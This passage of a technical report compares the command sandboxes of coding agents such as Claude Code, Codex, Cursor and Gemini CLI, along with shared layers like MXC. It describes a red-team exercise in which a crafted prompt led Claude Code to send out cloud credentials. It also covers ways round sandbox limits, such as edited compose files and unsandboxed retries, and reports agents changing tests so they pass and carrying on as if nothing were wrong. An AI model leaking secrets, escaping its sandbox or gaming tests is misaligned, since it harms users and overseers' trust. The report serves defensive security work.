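Among the public reports of actual damage or demonstrated attacks that the study collected, 42% involved harm outside the project: 15% to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets. A sandbox that allows writing only in the project might have prevented much of the damage to system files and the user's other files. The remaining 58% involved the project itself, where Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all let sandboxed commands write. People chose which incidents to report, so the real proportions may differ.

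A sandbox can also help when neither the model nor a reviewer has an obvious reason to object. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for a check based on the user's intentions to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and file reading would have prevented the leak.

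### Why some tools fail in a sandbox

In 41 of the study's 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to a GPU. Anthropic's documentation lists many tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox for various reasons.

Some tools work by sending requests to a more privileged program. The `docker` command relies on the Docker service, whose socket would give a command access to the host. On a Mac, `open` and `osascript` rely on Apple Events, which the sandbox blocks by default.

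Other tools fail because of how the sandbox handles network traffic. Most database clients don't use the egress proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host. On macOS, git can't use SSH in the sandbox because its connection can't log in to the proxy. Anthropic suggests switching to HTTPS. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself, so a test can reach a database it started but not one already running on the developer's machine.

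On macOS, tools written in Go, including `gh` and `terraform`, may fail to verify TLS certificates under Seatbelt, which prevents them from connecting securely.

Protected paths can also interfere with git merges and branch switches, which delete the old version of each affected file and write the new one. If a file is in a protected directory such as `.claude/skills`, the kernel blocks the deletion and git reports "unable to unlink old", even if the new version is a colleague's reviewed change.

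An agent may not understand why a command failed. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands without requesting more access. Betts and colleagues changed the harness to show which limit blocked the command and sometimes recommend requesting more access, and the agents then did much better on Cursor's internal benchmark. Claude Code similarly shows the host when it blocks a connection. Clear messages save time, but they may also make agents quicker to ask to leave the sandbox.

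### What exceptions do to the protection

Sometimes a small change to the command is enough. For example, the JavaScript test runner `jest` may hang in Claude Code's sandbox unless it runs with the option `--no-watchman`. Otherwise, the user can make one of three exceptions:

| Exception | What it applies to | Limits that remain while the command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a writable path or an allowed host | Every sandboxed command | All the other file and network limits |
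| Exclude a command from the sandbox | Every command line that matches the pattern | None from the sandbox |
| Approve a retry outside the sandbox | One run | None from the sandbox |

Anthropic recommends allowing access to an additional path or host when that solves the problem, because the command stays in the sandbox. But the new permission applies to every sandboxed command, so a malicious package can use it too. Allowing writes to a directory that contains programs is especially risky, because a sandboxed command could replace a program that the developer later runs.

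Claude Code runs a chained line outside the sandbox only if every command in it matches an exclusion, a rule meant to prevent accidental exclusions. If the user has excluded only `docker compose`, then `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox. But `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file that is usually in the workspace. The agent can edit that file and then run `docker compose` with the developer's full access, subject only to whatever approval the command needs.

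Suppose a project's tests need a database that is already running on the developer's Linux machine. `npm test` can't reach it from inside the sandbox, and adding `localhost` to the allowed hosts doesn't make a direct connection work. The quickest solution is to exclude `npm test` from the sandbox, but the agent runs this command often and can edit both the tests and `package.json`. The sandbox would still restrict harmless commands such as `ls`, but not the project's own code or the packages it loads when the tests run. Having the test command start its own database would be safer, because both would run inside the sandbox.

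In the mode that skips permission prompts, the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox without anyone's approval. A rule that requires a prompt for every such retry prevents this, because it applies even in that mode.

A prompt to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox may not show the user what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested agents on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, ran into a restriction and asked to run the command outside to finish the task. The prompt showed the command but not what it would delete, so a user could easily blame the sandbox for the failure and approve the retry. The study also found that repeated prompts like these push users to turn the sandbox off.

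### What administrators can enforce

An organisation can forbid some of these exceptions. Administrators who want to require Claude Code's sandbox can combine three settings:

- `enabled` turns the sandbox on.
- `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.
- `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, when set to false, disables retries outside the sandbox.

Developers can't override these values, but they can still exclude commands or add writable paths in their personal settings. Administrators can lock the lists of allowed hosts and readable paths, but Anthropic provides no lock for excluded commands or writable paths. Since version 2.1.285, if an administrator has disabled retries, Claude Code ignores exclusions and other loosening settings in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't use them to weaken the sandbox.

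Unless `failIfUnavailable` is set, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start. Similarly, GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents on it, applies no network restrictions if the sandbox software is missing from a custom image or can't create the sandbox (*Remote execution environment sandbox*). Codex instead refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the user's policy. Continuing without a sandbox avoids interrupting work, but users may think they are protected when they aren't. Requiring the sandbox, however, prevents Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where its sandbox doesn't run.

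Snowflake's coding agent also has a setting called `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, described in *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*. By default, the agent can ask to run a command on the host. With the setting off, only commands on an exclusion list can run there. Cursor lets administrators set policies that user and project sandbox files can't weaken.

Requiring a container is harder than requiring the command sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the command sandbox is the only kind of isolation Claude Code enforces itself. A team can put a development container in its repository, but developers can still start Claude Code outside it. To prevent that, the organisation needs device management tools or a list of software its computers may run.

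### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. It covers shell commands and the processes they start, but several other parts of Claude Code run outside it:

| Tool or process | What governs it |
|---|---|
| Tools that read and edit files | Permission rules, which can name paths |
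| Tools that search the web and fetch pages | Permission rules, which can name domains for fetching |
| Hooks | Nothing limits a running hook, but protected paths keep sandboxed commands from adding new ones |
| Local MCP servers | Permission rules control Claude's calls to a server, but the server itself has the user's full access |
| Screen control | A permission prompt for each application |

Screen control uses the developer's real desktop, so an application that Claude operates keeps its normal access to files and the network. Subagents use the same sandbox settings as the main session, so their shell commands have the same limits.

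Claude Code's sandbox settings don't limit Claude's file-reading tool. A permission rule that denies reading a file is a better way to protect it, because the rule applies to both that tool and sandboxed commands. Cursor has a single read-access setting that covers the agent's file reads, its searches and sandboxed commands.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, a design principle for protecting data from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), provides a way to judge such gaps. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

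A single sandboxed command comes close to meeting this standard. The kernel checks each file that the command or its child processes try to open, and their connections have to go through the proxy. A whole Claude Code session divides the work between the sandbox and permission rules, and it doesn't meet the standard because some accesses, such as a hook opening a file, don't have to pass either one. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) classifies fifteen ways an agent could read a protected file in one Claude Code configuration, including five that neither mechanism covered.

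Isolating the whole agent covers more, because file tools, hooks and local MCP servers that start inside the boundary must also cross it to reach the host. Gaps can remain, though. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can enclose all of Claude Code, protects a project's git hooks. But on Linux it lists the files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect the hooks in a repository that the agent clones later. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so it protects those hooks too.

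Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that a sandbox is effective only if it covers all the relevant effects of an agent's actions. They tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that can use its owner's files, email and other accounts, and three similar agents. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, was vulnerable to all five attacks meant to test sandboxing. NemoClaw, which runs all of OpenClaw in a container, was vulnerable to one.

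But 11 of the study's 16 attacks succeeded against NemoClaw. Most affected data or tools inside the boundary, for example by letting one user read another's information. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents, which strangers usually have fewer ways to contact, so the success rates don't apply to them. The weakness is still relevant to them, because a container limits access to the host but by default doesn't separate the programs inside it from each other.

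This conflicts with least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which each program should have only the rights it needs. A command sandbox inside the container can restrict individual commands further, if the container's settings allow nested sandboxing.

### Harm inside the boundary

Even complete mediation wouldn't stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. An agent that can fix a project's code can also damage it. In the public reports, agents replaced source files with placeholders and made tests pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. If the developer overlooks a bad change and merges it, the code may later run in production, outside the agent's sandbox.

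Some of this damage is reversible. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by the same researchers, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. Claude Code used YoloFS on the 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, such as when a deployment script deleted the source code. The user could still reject those changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to notice than it would be in a large project.

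Undoing file changes doesn't help once an agent has misused an outside service. Anthropic describes a case in which data left Cowork through an approved domain even though the sandbox worked as designed. The company now suggests treating approval of a domain as permission to use every function it offers, including uploads.

A sandbox also doesn't change what the harness sends to the model. Anthropic says the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another model provider with or without isolation. If an organisation isn't allowed to share a file with the provider, it has to keep the agent from reading that file.

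## Fitting a sandbox to a new operating system or agent

On macOS and Linux, a harness can restrict a single command with tools such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Windows has no close equivalent, and Codex had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, attributes the difficulty of sandboxing on Windows to its security model, which suits servers with many users better than short-lived sandboxes.

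OpenAI has described its Windows sandbox in more detail than most companies describe any part of their agents. Its engineers' notes on individual code changes are also public, so readers can see what went wrong during development.

### Why three Windows features didn't fit

Wiesen first considered AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for apps. It provides a real operating-system boundary, but it requires an app's access needs to be known in advance. Codex's needs can't be, because it starts shells, git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the agent chooses.

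Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, runs almost any software and isolates it better. But it cuts Codex off from the developer's real project, and Home editions of Windows don't include it.

The last option was integrity levels. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high, and a low process can't write to a medium file even if the file's ordinary permissions allow it. Codex could have run its commands at the low level and marked only the workspace as low, without administrator rights. Wiesen rejected this because the label isn't specific to Codex, so other low-level processes may be able to write to the workspace too.

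Google made the opposite choice for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. According to *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the native Windows sandbox assigns a low integrity level to the files and directories the agent needs to write to. The labels stay after the session ends, and users who want the old level back have to reset it themselves. Gemini CLI doesn't relabel system folders such as `C:\Windows`. This approach is much simpler than the one OpenAI eventually built, but it leaves the project with the weaker protection that Wiesen wanted to avoid.

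### A separate identity for writing

OpenAI's first design, the unelevated sandbox, works without administrator rights. It relies on three parts of Windows:

- A security identifier (SID) is the identity to which Windows attaches permissions. Each user, group and login session has one.
- An access control list (ACL) is attached to a file or directory and records what each SID may do with it.
- A token is attached to a process and records its identity and privileges.

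Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` that doesn't belong to any real user. It gives this SID permission to write in the working directory and any other directories the user has made writable, and explicitly denies it permission to write in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

1. The developer's own account must have permission to make the change.
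2. At least one SID on a restricted list in the token must also have permission. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers the computer's users.

The second check applies only to writing, so a command can still read anything the developer can. During a run of `npm test`, the checks would work like this:

| What the command tries to change | Developer's account | Restricted list | Result |
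|---|---|---|---|
| A build file in the project | Allowed | Allowed through `sandbox-write` | Succeeds |
| The developer's PowerShell start-up file, outside the project | Allowed | Not allowed | Fails |
| A git hook in the project's `.git` directory | Allowed | Denied to `sandbox-write` | Fails |
| A file in a shared folder that Everyone may change | Allowed | Allowed through Everyone | Succeeds |

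The last row was a gap in the sandbox. According to OpenAI's notes, the token has to include Everyone, so the sandbox initially couldn't protect folders that Everyone can write to. In November 2025, Codex began warning users about these folders. Two weeks later, it began adding an explicit denial for its own SID to each such folder it found. Windows checks denials first, so the sandbox's writes to those folders fail.

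Codex has to find these folders before it can protect them, but OpenAI limited the search to two seconds and excluded some directories from it. In May 2026, OpenAI still told users in its documentation to remove the broad permissions themselves if Codex showed the warning.

ACL entries stay on the disk after a command finishes, and all projects originally shared one SID, so a command run for one project could also write to other projects where Codex had set up the sandbox. OpenAI gave each workspace its own SID in February 2026. It had already moved the file that records these SIDs out of the workspace, because a sandboxed command could have changed it there.

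The design also made the sandbox slower to set up and harder to change. Windows may have to update permissions across a large project, and may have to do so again when the policy changes. On a Mac, Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile. Wiesen accepted these drawbacks as unavoidable in a sandbox flexible enough for a coding agent, but did not accept the design's weak network limits.

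### Network limits that programs could ignore

Creating a Windows Firewall rule generally requires administrator rights, so the unelevated sandbox tries to make common network tools fail instead. It sets proxy variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to an address on the developer's computer where nothing answers. Another variable makes git's SSH connections fail immediately. Codex also puts fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts in a directory that Windows searches before the ones containing the real programs.

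These changes stopped much of the ordinary traffic from git and package installers, but Wiesen calls them "advisory" because a program doesn't have to follow them. It can ignore the variables, start the real `ssh` by its full path or open a connection itself. Malicious code could do this, and harmless programs with their own network code would do it unintentionally.

Even with administrator rights, OpenAI couldn't write a suitable firewall rule for this design. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the git and Python processes that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block Python programs the developer runs. A rule for the developer's account would affect everything the developer does online. Windows Firewall also can't match `sandbox-write`, because it appears only on the token's restricted list and isn't the process's main identity.

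### Two users and a firewall rule

OpenAI's elevated sandbox therefore runs commands under a different main identity, as one of two local Windows users that Codex creates. Setting it up requires administrator rights. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. A program running as the offline user can't get around the rule by ignoring a proxy variable. Codex still uses write-restricted tokens, so the file limits work much as before.

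Each part of this change required more work.

Codex now has a separate set-up program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, that creates the users, stores their passwords and adds the firewall rules. Only this program needs administrator rights, so Codex itself can still run as the ordinary user.

At first, the set-up program encrypted the passwords while running as an administrator, so Codex couldn't decrypt them when it later ran as the developer. In January 2026, OpenAI switched to encryption that any account on the computer can undo, and moved the passwords to a folder that the sandbox users can't read. On that computer, the folder's permissions now protect the passwords more than the encryption does.

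**Reading files.** Commands in the unelevated sandbox run as the developer, so they can read the developer's files. The new users can't, because Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's home directory. The set-up program has to give them access to that directory and to places such as `C:\Program Files`. Granting this access can take a long time, so it happens in the background.

An agent may start working before the sandbox setup finishes. PowerShell, a standard Windows shell, can't use a project as its working directory unless it has access to every folder above the project. OpenAI solved this by creating a temporary link to the project from the sandbox user's home directory. If a directory is still unreadable later, the user can grant access to it for the current session with the command `/sandbox-add-read-dir`.

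**Starting commands.** Codex runs as the developer and couldn't reliably start a process with another user's restricted token. OpenAI added a second program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, to do this in stages:

1. Codex starts the command runner as the sandbox user, without the write restriction.
2. The runner creates a restricted version of its own token.
3. The runner starts the requested command with the restricted token.

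The added components created more ways for ordinary commands to fail. In December 2025, OpenAI fixed errors in commands that use a pipe, which passes one program's output to another. Models often write such commands. The elevated set-up also didn't work on non-English versions of Windows, because it looked for groups such as Administrators by their English names. OpenAI fixed that in January 2026.

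Some companies' computers block the elevated sandbox. OpenAI's *Windows*, a documentation page from May 2026, explains that company policy may forbid creating local users or changing the firewall. It may also allow the users but refuse the type of login they need, which produces Windows error 1385. Codex can then fall back on the unelevated sandbox, which has weaker network limits. Employees on these managed computers may therefore get less protection than someone using a personal laptop.

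OpenAI has continued to look for alternatives. In September 2026, it added an optional sandbox based on MXC (Microsoft Execution Containers), according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one Codex developer's work.

### Side effects outside Codex

Giving the new sandbox users access to the developer's files affected other programs. The elevated set-up made the developer's private SSH keys readable to those users, and OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, warns when other users can read a person's private keys.

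OpenAI confirmed the problem in February 2026 in *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*. The change excludes ten folders in the home directory from the access Codex grants, including `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.azure`, `.kube` and `.docker`. In April, OpenAI stopped changing permissions on the home directory as a whole. Codex also began reading the user's SSH settings to find keys stored elsewhere, such as in a folder called `.keys`, so that it could exclude those folders too.

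OpenAI made these changes to keep SSH working, but they should also protect credentials. On a new installation with the elevated sandbox, the malicious `npm test` from the earlier example would probably fail to read `~/.aws/credentials`, because it runs as a user without access to that folder. Codex's default settings on macOS and Linux would allow the read, and so would the unelevated sandbox.

Users have reported other problems, but the evidence for them is weaker. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes a GitHub discussion in which one user blamed Codex's permission changes for faults in the Vivaldi browser and in Cricut Design Space, a craft design program. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but removing Codex's ACL entries did, which makes the diagnosis plausible. Users also found that these entries remained after they uninstalled Codex. Gadget Hacks found no confirmation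 that OpenAI had fixed this.

On OpenAI's forum, EricGT (2026) quotes an April bug report about folders that ended up owned by `CodexSandboxOffline`. According to the report, Codex then couldn't write to them until an administrator repaired their permissions. This is one user's account of the cause.

Cursor avoided much of this work on Windows by running its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on a Windows computer. Betts and colleagues say a native version would be much harder to build, because most of Windows' sandboxing features suit browsers better than general developer tools. They are working with Microsoft on better sandboxing features.

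Codex users can also choose WSL2. The sandbox then needs no new Windows user accounts, but commands run in Linux. OpenAI also warns that working on files stored in Windows can be slower. A developer who builds Windows applications may therefore prefer the native sandbox despite its complexity.

### What Agent Safehouse found out about two agents

OpenAI built its Windows sandbox for an agent it already understood. Someone sandboxing another company's harness first has to learn what that harness needs. The agent may not start if the sandbox blocks a necessary file or host, but a sandbox that allows everything protects very little.

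Agent Safehouse, a project that analyses individual coding agents for this purpose, published reports on Cursor and Gemini CLI on February 12, 2026. Gemini CLI is open source, so Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* (2026) could quote the code. Cursor's public repository contains little more than a short introduction, a security policy and a bug report template. Agent Safehouse's *Cursor Agent* (2026) therefore relies mostly on outside documentation, leaked system prompts and other people's reverse engineering, and marks facts from these sources as inferred.

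| What the sandbox must account for | Cursor (every entry marked as inferred) | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | The editor's main process, its window, a process for extensions, terminal commands and MCP servers | Shells, git, a file-search program, outside editors, MCP servers and new copies of itself |
| Settings | A database in the user's application folder, and `.cursor` in the project | `~/.gemini`, `.gemini` in the project and a system-wide folder |
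| Credentials | The same database | The operating system's credential store, or an encrypted file in `~/.gemini` if that isn't available |
| Updates | `api.cursor.sh` | A package that checks for new versions; the search program is a separate download |
| Hosts for the model | `api2.cursor.sh` | Google hosts such as `generativelanguage.googleapis.com` and `cloudcode-pa.googleapis.com` |
| Hosts for usage data | `api3.cursor.sh` and Microsoft's servers | `play.googleapis.com` |

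Where an agent stores its settings affects how precisely a sandbox can protect them. If Agent Safehouse is right, Cursor's database contains the editor's ordinary state, its login information and the list of commands that may run without approval. An operating-system sandbox controls access to the whole file, so it can't let Cursor save its state while protecting that list. Gemini CLI keeps its settings and session history in separate files. A sandbox could make the settings read-only and leave the history writable, although the user would then have to change settings outside the sandbox.

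An agent may need some permissions only occasionally. For example, to log in with a Google account, Gemini CLI normally opens a browser and waits for the reply on a random local port. A sandbox that forbids programs to accept local connections would block this, but someone who tested the sandbox while already logged in might not notice until the login expired. Gemini CLI also lets the user log in by copying a code from the browser by hand.

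Blocking a file can also change an agent's behaviour without an obvious error. Gemini CLI looks for a `.env` file in the current directory, then in each directory above it, and finally in the home directory. If a sandbox hides everything outside the project, the agent may start without a setting the user expected it to load.

The Cursor report shows that studying a closed product from outside can miss safeguards. Its section on Cursor's built-in protection describes approvals and restrictions on where the agent may write, but omits the Seatbelt and Landlock sandbox that Betts and colleagues built. A reader could wrongly conclude that the operating system does not restrict Cursor's shell commands.

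Facts taken from code can also become outdated. In its February report, Agent Safehouse found six built-in Seatbelt profiles in Gemini CLI, two of which blocked the network completely. Google's documentation also lists six, but two profiles with stricter file rules replace the two that blocked the network. A user who followed the February report might ask for a profile that no longer exists.

### Telling the model what went wrong

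An agent in a new sandbox has to distinguish the sandbox's errors from ordinary ones. For example, "Operation not permitted" could come from the sandbox or from incorrect file permissions. An agent that treats a sandbox error as a file permissions problem may try to change the permissions or rerun the command.

Cursor's engineers first changed the description of the shell tool, which the model reads before it runs anything. The description now states whether commands can use files, git and the network under the user's settings, and how the agent can ask for more access. Betts and colleagues refined this text largely by hand. They ran a few common tasks, looked for unexpected behaviour, changed the wording and ran the tasks again.

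The description alone didn't stop agents from retrying blocked commands, so Cursor also began stating in the command's result which limit had blocked it. Agents then recovered much better, but Betts and colleagues publish no benchmark scores to show by how much. They also released the sandbox gradually to check that it didn't make Cursor worse to use.

A specific error message lets the agent request a narrower exception to the sandbox. Claude Code names the host that its proxy blocked, so in auto mode Claude can request access to just that host, and the file limits stay in place. With only a generic network error, Claude might ask to run the whole command outside the sandbox.

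This doesn't help with programs that ignore the proxy, because the proxy then has no refused host to report. Codex's unelevated Windows sandbox has a similar problem. A program that follows its proxy variables there tries to connect to an address where nothing answers, and a model could easily treat the failure as a broken proxy.

The harness also has to recognise a sandbox denial, or it can't offer an escalation. In August 2026, OpenAI changed how Codex handles a refused file edit on a remote computer. According to Navigara, Codex now treats the failure as a sandbox denial, so the user can approve another attempt without the sandbox.

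When the sandbox blocks a command, Gemini CLI shows the user a "Sandbox Expansion Request" that lists the extra directories or network access the command needs. According to Google, if the user agrees, the command gets those permissions for that run only. Gemini CLI can also ask before running commands that are likely to need more access, such as `npm install`, which avoids a failed first attempt. Granting specific permissions is safer than retrying with no sandbox, but the user still has to judge whether the command should have them.

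Betts and colleagues hope that future agents will learn a sandbox's limits during training. That could reduce failed attempts, but an agent trained on one set of limits might still need clear error messages when a user changes them.

### What depends on the operating system and what on the harness

Cursor separates the two kinds of work by giving its harness the same interface to the sandbox on every platform. The code behind that interface differs for macOS and Linux. Most tasks still have a part on each side:

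| Task | Operating system | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit writing | Seatbelt profiles, Linux mounts or Windows ACLs | Which directories the agent may change, and which of its own settings need protection |
| Limit the network | Network namespaces or firewall rules | Which hosts the agent itself needs, and which commands may go online |
| Start a command | Whether it needs another user or a helper program | Where the harness starts processes, and which tools bypass that point |
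| Handle a denial | The error that the program receives | How to recognise the error, explain it to the model and offer an escalation |

A common interface doesn't guarantee the same protection on every operating system. OpenAI added write protection for `.agents` to Codex's macOS and Linux sandboxes but forgot the Windows version. An engineer noticed the omission in February 2026 while writing the documentation. The month before, another developer had found that the Windows sandbox didn't protect `.git` when it was a file instead of a directory.

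These gaps are hard to notice because nothing fails when a protection is missing. OpenAI handled another platform difference more safely in February 2026, when it was preparing Codex to support read restrictions and only the macOS sandbox could enforce them. On Linux and Windows, Codex returned an error for such a policy, so a user who asked for restricted reading couldn't unknowingly run a command that could read the whole disk.

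## How far the protection carries over between agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each built a command sandbox for their own harness and had to solve many of the same problems. A developer who switches to another agent may have to set up the protection again. One response is to make isolation a shared layer beneath any agent, although keeping it inside each harness lets the people who build the agent fit the limits to that agent.

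### The case for a shared layer

In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) argues that a sandbox protects the user without depending on any model's judgement. Auto mode and Auto-review do depend on a model's judgement, and each is part of one company's product. Developers who try cheaper models, or models that run on their own computers, may have to do without them. Willison thinks safety matters especially with these models, because they make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

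Sakkinen, who develops the sandbox program Landstrip, wants the agent and the sandbox to be separate programs that run as separate processes. That way, an attacker who finds a bug in the harness doesn't automatically control the code that enforces the limits.

Microsoft (2026) wants Windows itself to confine agents, so that security doesn't depend only on the application and the model. This would also help companies whose employees use several agents. Microsoft's management service, Agent 365, can find agents on employees' computers. It covered OpenClaw first, and Microsoft planned to add others such as Claude Code.

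With a shared layer, fewer teams also have to get the difficult details right. OpenAI forgot to protect `.agents` in its Windows sandbox, and any company that maintains its own sandbox can make a similar mistake. But a flaw in a shared layer would affect every agent that uses it.

### The case for building it into the harness

A general sandbox can block a write but has no information about why the agent attempted it. The harness has that information, so it can explain the failure to the model, as Cursor's does, and ask the user for a narrow exception. A harness's developers also know which of its settings files could give it more power and which hosts it must connect to in order to use its model.

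A shared sandbox may not cover everything an agent does. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a guide for developers of an agent environment, separates the structured tools that the host program runs itself from the processes that the agent controls. The host program has to limit those tools, and an operating-system sandbox has to enclose every one of those processes. Adding the sandbox doesn't remove the need for the host program's limits.

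The two approaches overlap, because a company can publish the sandbox it built for its own agent, as Anthropic did with its sandbox runtime. OpenAI lets users run other programs under Codex's sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of an MCP server, which Codex doesn't normally sandbox.

### Three shared layers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), Anthropic's sandbox runtime and NVIDIA's OpenShell are all designed to work with more than one agent, but they require different changes.

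| | MXC | Anthropic's sandbox runtime | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to change | The harness must send its commands to MXC with a policy | Nothing in the agent if the runtime starts the whole agent; otherwise the harness must start each command through it | Nothing in the agent, but the policy must cover its programs and hosts |
| Published uses | GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, and Codex on Windows as an option | Claude Code, Goose and Pi | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, OpenCode and OpenClaw |
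| Systems | Windows 11 from version 24H2, Linux and macOS | macOS and Linux, with an early Windows version | Containers run through Docker |
| Stated maturity | Stable since October 2026, except for some backends | Beta research preview | Early preview |

Goose, Pi and OpenCode are coding agents that work with models from different companies. Docker Sandboxes also support several agents, but each agent gets a whole microVM.

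#### Microsoft Execution Containers

A harness gives MXC a command and a policy that lists the files, network access and screen functions the command may use. MXC chooses a backend to enforce the policy, starts the command, and returns its output and exit code. The default backend is bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and a system based on AppContainer on Windows, so MXC doesn't add a new kind of isolation on every system.

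OpenAI rejected AppContainer for Codex because AppContainer requires knowing in advance what an app will need. MXC's audit mode helps with this by recording what a tool uses and turning the record into a policy for Windows. But audit mode switches off the sandbox for that run, so Microsoft warns users never to use it on untrusted code. It also can't record what a program will need if the agent hasn't yet chosen or written that program.

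MXC can apply the same policy differently on two Windows computers. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), a study of the source code in June, found that MXC passed the whole policy to Windows in one call if Windows had the necessary function. On other computers, a standard build changed the access control lists on the user's real files, then reversed the changes afterwards, keeping a record so that it could clean up after a crash. OpenAI's Windows sandbox caused problems for other programs by changing the same kind of permissions.

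When Holmwood examined MXC, it was still an early preview. Microsoft warned in the project's repository that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some policies MXC generated were too permissive. In July, Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, a guide for a tool that can run commands through MXC, also told users not to rely on MXC as a security boundary in production.

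Microsoft removed the warning from the repository on October 6, 2026 and published the first stable version the next day, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) also reported that MXC was generally available on Windows 11.

No backend changed when the warning disappeared, so its removal alone doesn't show that the isolation improved. Microsoft had fixed some earlier gaps by then. For example, a policy on Windows could now deny access to particular paths. The developer's notes still recommend MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a boundary against a determined attacker.

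GitHub uses MXC for local sandboxing in Copilot's command-line agent. It released a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), and the feature became generally available on October 7. Once a user runs `/sandbox enable`, Copilot's shell commands run under the sandbox's limits. Administrators can enforce a policy through Microsoft Intune or similar software for managing company devices.

Network limits differ between platforms, although GitHub promises "a consistent isolation experience regardless of your operating system". On macOS, MXC rejects rules that allow or deny particular hosts, because Seatbelt can't enforce them. Microsoft suggests putting the list of hosts on a proxy instead, and by October MXC could block traffic that bypassed the proxy. Anthropic's runtime also uses Seatbelt but supplies such a proxy itself, so its users can list hosts directly.

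#### What Codex needed to use MXC

Codex users can select MXC on Windows with the setting `windows.sandbox = "mxc"`. According to Navigara, OpenAI also added a preference, off by default, that uses MXC when it is available and otherwise keeps the sandbox the user has configured. If a user selects MXC explicitly, Codex doesn't switch to another sandbox when MXC is unavailable.

MXC saved OpenAI from building another isolation mechanism, but OpenAI still had to change the harness. It had to send both commands and file edits through MXC, pass on the user's permissions, make Codex detect when MXC had blocked something, and reject combinations of settings that MXC couldn't support.

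A Codex setting can forbid sandboxed commands from running local servers or connecting directly to programs on the same computer. MXC can't enforce this ban because its local connections work in both directions, so Codex allows local connections under MXC by default. If the user has forbidden them, Codex refuses to combine MXC with its managed proxy.

Allowing local connections also turns off some of Codex's checks on private network addresses, although the proxy's list of domains still applies. A developer who switches to MXC without changing anything else could therefore keep the same approved hosts but lose those checks.

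Company policies may also stop applying. Administrators can limit which of Codex's older Windows sandboxes employees may use, but in September this setting didn't restrict MXC. An organisation that had approved only the older elevated sandbox couldn't rely on the setting to block MXC.

#### Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic publishes its sandbox runtime as a separate package that can restrict any process. A user can run a whole agent inside it, or a developer can use it to sandbox individual commands. Sandboxing the whole agent requires less integration, but it puts the harness, its settings and its commands under one policy.

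Apache Magpie, a framework for automating software project maintenance, uses this first option for Goose. Its *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that runs the whole Goose process inside the runtime. According to *sandbox-runtime* (2026), a page of personal notes, a developer has written a Pi extension that uses the runtime.

*Sandbox Runtime (Python)* also builds on the design, reimplementing it for Python programs. It lists agents, MCP servers and single shell commands as possible uses, and keeps the label "Beta Research Preview".

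Windows is the main gap. Grida describes the runtime's Windows version as alpha and uses only the macOS and Linux versions as its reference. Crabbox left out Windows support because Anthropic still marked it as not ready. Users of the runtime also have to write a settings file to suit each agent, since each needs different folders and hosts.

#### OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs the agent in a container. A policy in a YAML settings file limits the agent's access to files, credentials and networks. OpenShell enforces the policy from outside the agent's process, so a hijacked agent can't simply rewrite it.

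NVIDIA (2026) claimed in March that users could switch agents by changing only the last word of the command that starts the sandbox, such as replacing `claude` with `codex` to run Codex instead of Claude Code. This works for the container because one shared image includes both agents.

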